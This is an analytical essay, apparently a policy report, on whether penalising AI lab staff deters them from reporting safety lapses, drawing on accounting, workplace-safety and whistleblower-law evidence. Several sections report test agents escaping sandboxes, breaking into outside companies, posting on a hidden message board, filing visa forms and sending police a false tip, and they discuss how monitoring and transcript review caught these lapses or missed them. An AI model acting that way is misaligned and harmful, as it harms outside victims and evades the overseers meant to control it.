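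Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, examined whether clawbacks encourage companies to report material misstatements as revisions rather than restatements. She classed 29% of revisions as suspect because they met at least one test of materiality, such as exceeding a common size threshold. Companies were 15% to 29% more likely to report these suspect revisions when managers faced a clawback for a restatement. These published figures are safer to use than the more dramatic ones from an early version of the work. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019), Thompson put the suspect share at 45% and wrote that companies with clawbacks had reported 70.1% of their material errors as revisions, compared with 26.8% at companies without them.

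Two of her results are directly relevant to how a lab might write a penalty. The link with clawbacks was especially strong where the policy allowed the company to take money back without any finding of misconduct. A manager who will lose a bonus despite having done nothing wrong has an obvious reason to argue that the error was small. In the early version, the link was also stronger when an error met fewer of the tests for materiality, which left managers more room for judgement.

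The companies in Thompson's sample were not a random selection of adopters, and a revision that crosses a size threshold may still reflect an honest opinion. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, gives some reason to think that it often does. They read companies' correspondence with the Securities and Exchange Commission about accounting errors. In most cases, managers had judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold, but they tended to say so openly. These managers had little chance to hide their reasoning because they were answering a regulator's questions, so the study is weaker evidence of what companies do when nobody asks.

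A milder label delays information even when the error is published. Thompson found that investors reacted about as badly to material revisions as to restatements, once she accounted for the errors' importance. But the difference between their reactions to material and immaterial revisions appeared only over a month, not in the three days around the announcement. A month's delay can lose investors some money. At an AI lab, if an engineer files an open connection as a routine configuration fix, the safety team may take a month to notice it, and other agents could run from the same faulty template in the meantime.

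The Commission later closed this gap. NDSU, Thompson's university, reports that the clawback rule cited her study several times and made quiet revisions a trigger as well. Executives now gain much less by calling an error immaterial, although they still gain if they can persuade the auditor that it needs no correction. Accounting Today reports that Pyzoha proposed a different remedy, limiting executives' influence over the decision. A lab could apply both ideas by basing any penalty on what a person did, regardless of how the event is classified, and by having someone with no pay at stake classify it.

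### Bonuses for low injury counts

Factories have long paid bonuses to staff who report few injuries. A worker might receive $100 for a year without reporting one, or a whole team might lose its bonus when one member reports a cut hand. Workers can see that reporting an injury costs them money, although losing a bonus is not quite a pay penalty because the employer never accuses anyone of a lapse.

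There is little evidence that these bonuses suppress reports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the research in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). It found 26 relevant studies from 2001 to 2011, of which six evaluated safety incentives and only two looked at reporting. Both found no effect, but one of them studied rewards for safe behaviour, such as suggesting improvements, which give nobody a reason to hide an injury. The conclusion that bonuses for low injury counts do not suppress reports therefore rests on a single survey, which asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplace reported injuries. The nurses' impressions may differ from how often people actually reported them.

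Three other studies found fewer injuries where employers offered incentives, which could mean the incentives worked. But none measured how much the incentives affected reporting, and their authors acknowledged that workers might conceal injuries to keep a bonus. Only one study separated the two types of programme. It found that injury rates fell with rewards for safe behaviour and didn't change with bonuses for low injury counts.

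GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials. Several expected workers to stay silent when the reward was large and the injury was minor or easy to hide. They thought team prizes would make this worse because workers would pressure injured colleagues not to report. Some added that this is hard to test because researchers can't see workers' medical records and so can't identify those who never reported. These opinions are plausible, but they rest on reasoning about incentives, as do the other arguments in this debate.

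The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, fits their account. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. Both the bonuses and the fear of reprisals would discourage reporting, so we can't tell from this case how much the bonuses contributed.

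The biggest gap in the evidence is on demerit systems, which punish staff for unsafe acts with warnings, demotion or dismissal and are the practice most like a pay penalty. GAO estimated that almost 70% of American manufacturers had these systems in 2010, while only 22% paid bonuses for low injury counts, but it found no study of how demerit systems affect workers' behaviour. Its experts thought the design would matter. A factory that disciplines anyone it sees without goggles may not discourage injury reports, but one that looks for a broken rule only after somebody reports an injury probably will.

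The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, has shifted its position on safety incentive programmes. In 2016 it amended its record-keeping rules to ban retaliation against workers who report injuries. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018), the rule's preamble treated incentive programmes as generally suspect. Under a new administration, OSHA (2018) explained that an employer may withhold a bonus because of a reported injury, as long as it takes adequate precautions to keep people willing to report.

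OSHA doubted that a promise of no retaliation would be enough by itself, particularly when reporting means losing a "substantial reward". It suggested that employers also reward staff for identifying hazards, train them in their right to report, and measure how willing they are to do so. The memo cites no research showing that these precautions work. OSHA did recognise that the size of the reward matters, but it was thinking of prizes and monthly bonuses, which are far smaller than a $2 million block of unvested stock.

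### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

Transocean, an offshore drilling contractor, owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. In a filing the next year, the company still described 2010 as its "best year in safety performance" by its own statistical measures. It also paid executives part of their safety bonus.

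Transocean (2011) explained in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission that safety determined a quarter of the target bonus and that the company measured safety in two equally weighted ways.

- **The injury rate** counted every work-related death, and every injury or illness that needed more than minor first aid, for each 200,000 hours worked. A death counted the same as a wound that needed stitches. The rate was 0.74 against a target of 0.73, which would have earned executives 95.2% of the target payment.
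- **The severity rate** gave each incident between 1 and 30 points according to how badly it could have hurt someone. A potential fatality scored 30 and a case needing only medical treatment scored 3. The result was 35.4 against a target of 38, which earned 134.8%.

The injury-rate and severity measures together produced a payout of 115%. The board's pay committee cut the injury-rate part to zero because of the deaths but kept the severity part, which left a safety payout of 67.4%. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) reports that the chief executive, Steve Newman, received a total bonus of $374,062. By the company's percentages, about $140,000 of that came from the safety measure. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that, after widespread press coverage, the senior executives said they would give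 their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

These numbers are possible even if Transocean's crews hid no injuries. A large company can have fewer injuries on 120 other rigs and still lose one rig to a blowout, and a measure based on injuries to workers doesn't count the oil spill. However, each rig's managers scored the severity of its incidents, so they could have understated it. The company reviewed their scores but says little in the letter about how.

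The committee had been much harsher the year before. It cancelled the executives' entire bonuses for 2009 after deaths in four regions within a short time, and the Deepwater Horizon exploded the following April. The explosion makes it hard to cite Transocean as a case where taking pay away worked, though one disaster can't show that the penalty failed to make executives more careful.

AI labs could make the same mistake about what to count. A lab that rewarded managers for few reported lapses might see fewer typing errors and less late paperwork but learn nothing about whether an agent could escape its sandbox. Managers would also have a reason to tell an engineer who had left a connection open that it was hardly worth reporting.

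### When reporting an accident could cost someone a job

*Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?* (Morantz and Mas, 2008) is the study that best distinguishes a fall in accidents from a fall in reporting. It examined a large American retail chain that began to test employees for drugs whenever they reported an accident at work, so a report could get a drug user fired. The study compared 17 districts that introduced the tests with others that had not, using records from 2002 to 2007. Claims for injuries that needed treatment but no paid time off fell by about 15%.

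If the tests had persuaded people to give up drugs or work more carefully, injuries of all kinds should have fallen. If people were keeping quiet instead, reports should have fallen most for injuries that are easy to hide. Morantz and Mas therefore compared different types of injury. They estimated that compensation claims for injuries that develop gradually, such as repetitive strain, fell by about 35%, and other claims by about 13%. First-aid reports of cuts, which are hard to hide from colleagues, rose by about 19%, while other first-aid reports fell by about 27%.

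This pattern looks a lot like workers failing to report injuries, though the paper calls it only "circumstantial evidence". Among injuries that needed a doctor, claims for cuts fell about as much as claims for other injuries. The chain's rules also exempted gradual injuries from the drug test, so workers had no good reason to hide them unless they didn't know about the exemption. And drug users may have had more minor injuries than other people, in which case minor injury claims would fall most if the tests made them stop using drugs.

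Full-time staff, who had the most to lose, changed their behaviour far more than part-time staff. Among full-time staff, recent hires changed the most. The paper suggests that losing a new job so soon might look bad to other employers, or that recent hires had less money to fall back on. Recent hires at an AI lab have a similar problem, since most of their equity has not vested.

American pilots face a related choice about their own health, because they can lose the medical certificate they need to fly if they are diagnosed with an illness. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots for a study published in 2022, and 56% said they had avoided medical care for fear of losing the certificate. Pilots with this fear may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. An illness also differs from a safety lapse, but many of these pilots withheld information relevant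 to safety because disclosing it could endanger their income, even though they faced no fine.

### Supervisors and workplace climate

Fear of discipline is common in ordinary workplaces too. Drug Policy Facts' *Post-Accident Drug Testing As A Disincentive to Accident Reporting* cites a US survey in which 67% of occupational health practitioners had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury or illness. Only 46% thought this fear had at least a minor effect on the accuracy of injury records, which suggests that some workers report despite being afraid.

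GAO concluded from its review that the way managers treat safety day to day may matter more than any single bonus or penalty. Four of the 26 studies it reviewed examined whether a good safety culture, with open communication and proper training, encouraged people to report injuries or accidents. Three found that it did, and one did not. Two of those three shared an author, and most of the four used samples that may not have been typical.

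In her classic 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer errors, but they recorded more. She thought nurses on those teams felt able to discuss mistakes, while nurses under authoritarian managers hid them. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations. If she was right, a hospital that paid bonuses for low error counts would have rewarded the managers whose nurses hid mistakes.

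Research on workplace accidents suggests that employees report more when supervisors enforce safety rules. In *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, Probst (2015) surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations. Supervisor enforcement predicted how many accidents employees left unreported more consistently than the wider safety climate did. In earlier work with Armando Estrada, Probst had found more unreported accidents where enforcement was inconsistent. Employees who hear about the rules every week may regard reporting as one of them. The findings come from surveys taken at a single time, so the explanation may instead be that careful organisations have both firmer supervisors and more candid staff.

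These results are somewhat encouraging for pay penalties. A lab can probably insist on the network check, and correct engineers who skip it, without discouraging them from reporting. OSHA draws a similar distinction when it advises employers to enforce work rules whether or not anyone reports an injury. But the results are weaker evidence about large pay penalties, because the supervisors in these surveys could mostly use only praise, correction and ordinary discipline, and could not cancel a sum large enough to buy a house.

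### How far the findings apply to AI researchers

The percentages in these studies shouldn't be applied to a lab. For example, a 40% drop in imaginary executives' willingness to accept a restatement can't be used to estimate how many engineers would hide an open connection. But the conditions under which people kept quiet or softened their descriptions may carry over.

Lapses at AI labs are often easy to hide. An agent test that ended without harm leaves no visible injury, so it is more like a strained wrist than a cut hand. Staff also have a lot of room to choose how they describe a lapse. "The sandbox had internet access overnight" and "updated network settings before the second run" could both accurately describe the same event. Engineers can disagree about whether a setting deserves a safety report, just as finance chiefs can disagree about materiality after decades of accounting guidance.

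The effect of large equity stakes is harder to predict. Executives with more incentive pay resisted corrections more strongly, and full-time shop staff reacted more than part-timers. Both findings suggest that researchers with millions at stake would be especially reluctant to report their own lapses. But many researchers, unlike the shop workers, already have a fortune in vested shares or could quickly find another well-paid job, so they may fear a penalty less.

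Injury studies may also understate the problem, because an injured worker has a reason to report. She needs treatment and often compensation, and her report need not imply that she did anything wrong. The engineer gets neither, and by reporting she admits that she left the route open. On the other hand, researchers who joined a lab because they worry about dangerous AI may report even when it hurts them, and none of these studies measured a motive like that.

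The executives' case also differs because an auditor checks a company's accounts, and highly paid executives were noticeably less inclined to resist when the auditor was good. Reliable logs might have the same effect at a lab, but the lab would still need its engineers to explain why a connection was open and say whether the rest of the team also leaves connections open.

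## Would AI labs find out about lapses anyway?

An AI agent leaves a fuller record of its work than almost any employee does. A lab can store every command the agent runs, every website it visits and the text in which it reasons about its next step. Several labs kept such records in 2026 and still learned of serious incidents weeks or months late. If somebody read all of the records promptly, the lab would learn about incidents without waiting for anyone to report them, and it would lose little information if penalties discouraged self-reporting.

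### How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's technical report dates it to July 11–13. The intruders were OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe.

Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal network. Staff who looked into it found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that it had already cancelled some of them. That was how OpenAI learned it was responsible, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). This was nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it publicly.

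OpenAI's monitoring had detected a problem much earlier. On June 27 a tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the same type of hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By July 4 the agents' activity had taken down an internal software service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on July 7, four days before the break-in began.

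OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

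OpenAI doesn't make clear in its published timeline why the May observation went no further, and it doesn't mention fear of punishment. The team may have told a manager who did nothing, thought the behaviour a curiosity, or preferred not to hold up a training run. OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the agents' behaviour (METR, 2026). But the review covered events only from June 26 and excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, so it could not establish who knew what in May.

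### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

Anthropic discovered break-ins by its Claude models because its rival OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted it to check. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which the models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in total. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30, according to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months.

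The lapse was made by a contractor, Irregular, an Israeli company that builds mock networks for hacking tests. It had left internet access on when it should have been off, and had given one fictional target a name that belonged to a real company's website. The lapse closely resembles the engineer's open connection, and it spread the way a faulty template would. EDRM (2026), a group for specialists in electronic evidence, notes that Irregular ran the test environments behind Anthropic's disclosure, Meta's disclosure and one of OpenAI's.

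Google was affected too. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing* reports that Google's models entered three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular told Google about it in late July. Irregular called it "the same issue". It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone at Irregular had noticed the connection in the spring. If someone had, an early report could have warned four labs.

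Irregular published its own review on August 14, but The Record points out that it never gave a total number of incidents, only terms such as "several" and "a handful". So even after an official investigation, outsiders could not tell how many incidents there had been.

A lab can also search its records and still miss an incident. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, that its first review had missed, according to *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (The Indian Express, 2026).

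That first review focused on hacking tests, in which internet access was supposed to be off. Anthropic then widened the search to tests that deliberately used live websites, and found the visa applications and the false murder tip that Kahn describes. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that an agent submitted the tip on July 18, Anthropic found it on September 28, and Philadelphia police heard about it on October 7. Anthropic also found the other cases in late September, according to a White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

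Accounts differ on when the agents filed the visa forms. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one form to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates the 19 to August 2025. If the official is right, Anthropic took more than a year to notice those 19 forms.

It is harder to name a human lapse here. Somebody at Anthropic let agents practise on live websites, an approved way of testing them, and the safeguards did not stop an agent from submitting a real form. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

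### Discovery by outsiders

The quickest discovery came in October. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, told about 40 agents to fetch the answers to maths problems that did not exist and never to give up. On October 20 the agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark named in the task. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch spotted the traffic itself, while Trajectory Labs found out by rereading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* lists three such events in October and says the agents accessed no private data. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on November 2.

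Trajectory Labs was studying misbehaviour, so somebody was always going to read those transcripts. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was similarly quick to report an incident in its own tests, publishing an account on August 4 of events from July 25–28. When a lab runs an ordinary test of whether an agent can complete a form, nobody is sure to read the transcripts, because the lab mostly wants the score.

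No transcript would contain the main human lapse at Trajectory Labs either. Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company has admitted running the experiment without Epoch's permission and with too few extra protections. The company's researchers could have known both things before the first agent started.

Outsiders sometimes notice an incident long before the public learns who caused it. SiliconANGLE reports that in June a moderator of a little-used German-language wiki found messages that AI agents had left for one another and started deleting them. Independent researchers later recovered about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, they infer that OpenAI's employees found out at the time, because the posts almost stopped a day later. OpenAI confirmed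 its agents' role in September. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew within weeks and told nobody outside the company for about three months.

A trace on a public website may not identify the company responsible. The research group Transluce publishes agent activity it finds online on its *Incident Investigations* page, which includes a case from October where both the model and its operator are unknown.

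### How long discovery took

| What the agents did | Date | When the responsible company knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | 9 days from the start |
| Broke into three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Late July | Up to three or four months |
| Broke into three companies (Google) | May | Late July | Two to three months |
| Gained access to further outside systems (Anthropic) | January | By September 9 | Up to about eight months |
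| Sent police a false tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Filed 20 visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August, year disputed | Late September | One to five months, or over a year |
| Probed Epoch AI's website (Trajectory Labs) | October 20 | By October 21 | About a day |

These delays probably understate how long discovery takes, because the table includes only lapses that someone has already found. A lapse that happened last spring and is found next year would have a longer delay than any in the table.

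The known cases are also skewed towards harmful ones. In nearly all of them the agents touched somebody else's systems, which is what investigators were searching for. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but this is a rate of break-ins and a poor guide to how often people made mistakes. A search for break-ins would overlook near misses such as the engineer's.

For the same reason, self-reports may matter even though none of these incidents is known to have come to light through one. If an employee had owned up in time, the lab would have fixed the fault and probably had no incident to announce. Anthropic says only that it found "most" of its latest cases by reviewing transcripts, so the others may have come to light in other ways.

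### What logs record and what only people know

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) considers how an agent's use of tools and its written reasoning can help investigators find the cause of an incident. A machine can store both, so a lab can establish when an agent had a connection, how the agent used it, and often what the agent was trying to achieve. A well-kept system will also record who changed a setting and when.

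For the engineer's test, such records would show an open route and when she closed it. They would not show that she had skipped the check because her team always skips it, or that a colleague had wondered aloud about the template over lunch and then dropped the subject. The lab would need those facts to know whether to repair one test or fifty.

The June 27 alarm at OpenAI shows that knowing what happened is different from knowing why people responded as they did. A machine detected the activity and people investigated it. OpenAI's report gives their decision in one sentence, without the reasons. Everyone on call may have agreed that the run was harmless, or one of them may have wanted to stop it but been reluctant to say so, or learned from experience that stopping a run makes enemies. Only the people involved can say which it was, and a lab needs to know if it wants a better decision next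 time.

When managers ignore a warning sent by email or chat, a record remains, but nobody is likely to look for it until something has gone badly wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists a press report on the Hugging Face case alleging that OpenAI ignored employees who said it wasn't doing enough about security. If so, OpenAI had the information in May or June but lacked someone willing to act on it, and protecting self-reports would not have solved that problem.

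Over time, machine records will reveal more of the lapses that only staff know about today. OpenAI found that a review system it already ran on its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions if it had covered the tests. It is now using much more computing power to monitor agents' reasoning. A better model next year can also reread the transcripts of everything agents did this year, so an engineer whose stock vests over four years can't assume that a secret will stay safe. This is an argument for penalties, at least for lapses that show up in an agent's behaviour.

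Even a lab that eventually detects every lapse would want its staff to report lapses first, because a report the next morning is more useful than a discovery two months later. Anthropic took 72 days to find one false tip, much longer than the three days the agents needed to break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems.

More monitoring also produces more flags to sort through. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that labs' agents had been involved in tens of thousands of incidents, most not known to have caused harm. With that many flags, a lab needs people who can say which to read first.

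### OpenAI's new reporting framework

In September OpenAI said it would soon introduce a new framework for reporting misalignment, which here means agents behaving in ways their developers did not intend. The Indian Express, which relays the statement from Reuters, gives no further detail, so the framework could cover employees' reports to OpenAI, OpenAI's reports to outsiders, or both. In its technical report, OpenAI also promises a stronger and more centralised process for responding to incidents.

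A channel for employees would address what went wrong in May, when one team saw something odd and the people in charge of security did not learn what it meant. Employees can also report a model's behaviour more easily than their own. The engineer could write that an agent had internet access overnight without saying who gave it access.

Any competent investigator who follows up on a report will ask who set up the test. If the channel promises protection for reports about models but not for the lapses behind them, the employee who set up the test has a reason to report only what the agent did. OpenAI would then receive mainly information that its logs already contain.

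### Which lapses are likely to come to light

A lapse is very likely to surface if an agent went on to affect someone outside the lab. The victim may complain, traces remain on other people's servers, and labs now search their transcripts for such cases. Discovery may take months, and a first search can fail, as the January break-in showed, but an employee would be unwise to risk several million dollars by staying silent.

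Wrong settings and disabled safeguards can be nearly as easy to find, even when they led to no incident. An automatic check before each test can catch them if the lab has written down its requirements and the check also covers contractors. At Irregular, neither the contractor's controls nor the labs' own caught the open connections for weeks.

A lab is much less likely to find out about a lapse when it is something a person failed to do or say. An engineer can tick a box to confirm a check she never made. A researcher can see strange behaviour and keep it to himself, and a manager can tell his team in the corridor to skip a step and get the results out. None of these lapses need leave a trace, and if the agent causes no problems that night, nobody has a reason to ask. According to the economic argument, these are the lapses for which docking the pay of people who come forward would do a lab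 the most harm.

Even an easily discovered lapse usually results from one that is harder to discover. Anthropic could learn from transcripts that its agents had been online when they shouldn't have been, but it or its contractor would have had to ask someone to find out why nobody had checked.

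## What protection do AI lab staff have when they report?

Staff will tell a lab frankly why nobody checked an open connection only if they think it is safe to do so. Company policies, a California law and European rules offer some protection to AI lab staff who report problems, and a bill in Congress would add more. But these mainly protect whistleblowers, and they mostly leave an employer free to punish the lapse that a report describes.

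Punishment for a lapse can be hard to separate from punishment for reporting it. If the engineer's report is the lab's only evidence of the open route, the lab would not have cut her bonus without it, so she could argue that reporting cost her the money. Only a promise of limited immunity would save her from having to make that argument.

### Anthropic's policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it manages the most severe risks from its models. AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing systems at AI companies, describes the procedure in its assessment *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Employees and board members can report a suspected breach anonymously through a reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports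 about him go to the company's president instead. An engineer can therefore report a breach without going through the manager who decides her bonus.

Anthropic treats raising such a concern internally as legally protected from retaliation, although AIWI could not yet tell which law Anthropic is relying on. AIWI describes no promise to spare an employee from punishment if she reports a breach she caused. On that account, someone who reports her own lapse has the same protection as someone who reports a colleague's. Anthropic should not punish her for reporting it, but it could still dock her pay for the lapse.

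The engineer's lapse may not fall under the policy. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, deals largely with company-wide matters such as a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. An engineer who leaves a route open overnight does not obviously breach it. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote.

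Anthropic also promised to check compliance with the reporting policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI says no other leading lab had publicly made such a commitment, and suggests measuring the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. If Anthropic published these figures, staff could judge how well it had kept its promise.

AIWI also cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This figure doesn't measure how many internal reporters suffer retaliation. Most people tell their employer first, including about 75% of those in successful cases at the Commission in 2021, so internal reporters would make up most of the retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than reporting externally.

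### OpenAI's policy

Under its Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January, OpenAI (2026) handles reports in two ways. If a report alleges misconduct, an investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a rule. If a report raises an AI safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI does not regard this second process as a formal investigation.

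The engineer would much prefer the second process, and she could reasonably describe her report as a concern about weak testing procedures. But in the policy, OpenAI does not promise to keep the report in that process once somebody asks who set up the test.

If the case became a misconduct investigation, much would depend on how OpenAI classified the lapse. Its examples of misconduct include breaches of its AI safety policies only when they are intentional. This is better for people who make honest mistakes than OpenAI (2024), which listed violations of those policies without mentioning intent. The examples of security misconduct, which include improper system access, bypassing access controls and mishandling restricted data, still have no intent requirement. An open route out of a sandbox might count as a breach of AI safety policy, security policy or both.

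The word "intentional" also sets a different threshold for misconduct than a just culture does. If an engineer skips a compulsory check because her whole team skips it, OpenAI could treat that as misconduct, whereas David Marx would only coach her.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. But its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which could cover a lower rating and smaller bonus after a self-report. The investigator also takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on any discipline, who for an engineer in a small team may well be the person who sets her pay. For some kinds of complaint, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation, but an annual bonus or stock grant could come months later.

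Contractors have a less direct way to report. OpenAI asks members of its extended workforce to report first to their own employer, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. Their employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate". A contractor's mistake caused incidents at several labs in 2026, so this extra step could delay some of the reports that labs most need.

Staff may find it hard to enforce even a generous company policy. AIWI points out that such policies create legal rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time, and these terms typically preserve management's discretion.

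### Protection in law

*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff that Kodama and Chen (2026) wrote for METR, sets out the California and European rules.

| | What the report must concern | Who can receive it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for staff who assess or manage risk | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for AI developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, or covered colleagues who can act on it | In force |
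| California's general whistleblower law, for all employees in the state | A breach of any state or federal law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, supervisors, or colleagues who can act on it | In force |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks from the company's models | Competent authorities | Enforcement from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, or colleagues who can act on it | Pending in Congress |

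All four protect the person for passing on information. None of the provisions described here gives her immunity for a lapse of her own.

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires that large developers let covered staff report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. The engineer may not be covered if she runs tests and somebody else assesses the risks. Even if she is covered, a harmless open connection may not count as a substantial danger of catastrophe.

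California's general whistleblower law could help her more, because it protects employees who report a breach of state law to a supervisor. SB 53, a state law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If her lab's framework promises to isolate agent tests from the internet, the open route may breach the framework and therefore state law. The lab could not then retaliate against her for reporting the breach, but it could still penalise her for leaving the route open. A possible fine also gives the lab a reason to blame her instead of its own procedures.

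The state separately requires developers to report incidents, but the threshold is high. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. The state is therefore unlikely to learn of a near miss inside a lab unless the lab volunteers it.

The European code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta has declined. Signatories promise not to retaliate in any form, and the listed examples of retaliation include "negative evaluations". OpenAI's own definition is less strict because it excludes performance management. But the signatories' promise covers people who give information to the authorities, so it would not obviously help an engineer who tells only her employer. From August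 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law also have enforceable rights under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, as Kodama and Chen explain.

The code also comes closest to addressing how labs pay people. Signatories must maintain channels for concerns, let staff challenge decisions about risk, and keep risk-management staff independent and "incentivized to correctly estimate risk". A bonus for a low number of reported lapses would be hard to reconcile with that commitment, as would a penalty that gave a risk assessor a reason to play down her findings. However, the code lets companies design any incentives themselves, and an engineer who runs tests may not count as risk-management staff.

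European authorities also depend on frank accounts. A signatory must report the root cause of a serious incident and the chain of events that led to it, and will often need its staff's help to explain the cause.

### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise discriminating against employees and contractors for any "lawful act" of providing information about a covered problem. It would protect reports to a supervisor as well as reports to the government.

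Under the bill, an employee who won a case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. She would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could generally go to court if no decision came within 180 days. No contract could make her give up these rights or take the dispute to arbitration first. The bill doesn't mention stock, so compensation for lost unvested shares would depend largely on whether a court treated them as lost pay.

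It is unclear whether the bill would cover the open connection. The bill defines a security vulnerability as a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI. The engineer's connection let an agent reach the outside world, which is a different danger unless someone could also have used it to copy the model. If she reported the connection and the lab ignored a substantial danger to the public, the bill would be much more likely to cover her complaint about the lab's inaction than her original confession.

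*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress in August 2026 to widen the protections on offer. Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers by then, and they seem eager to investigate technology companies.

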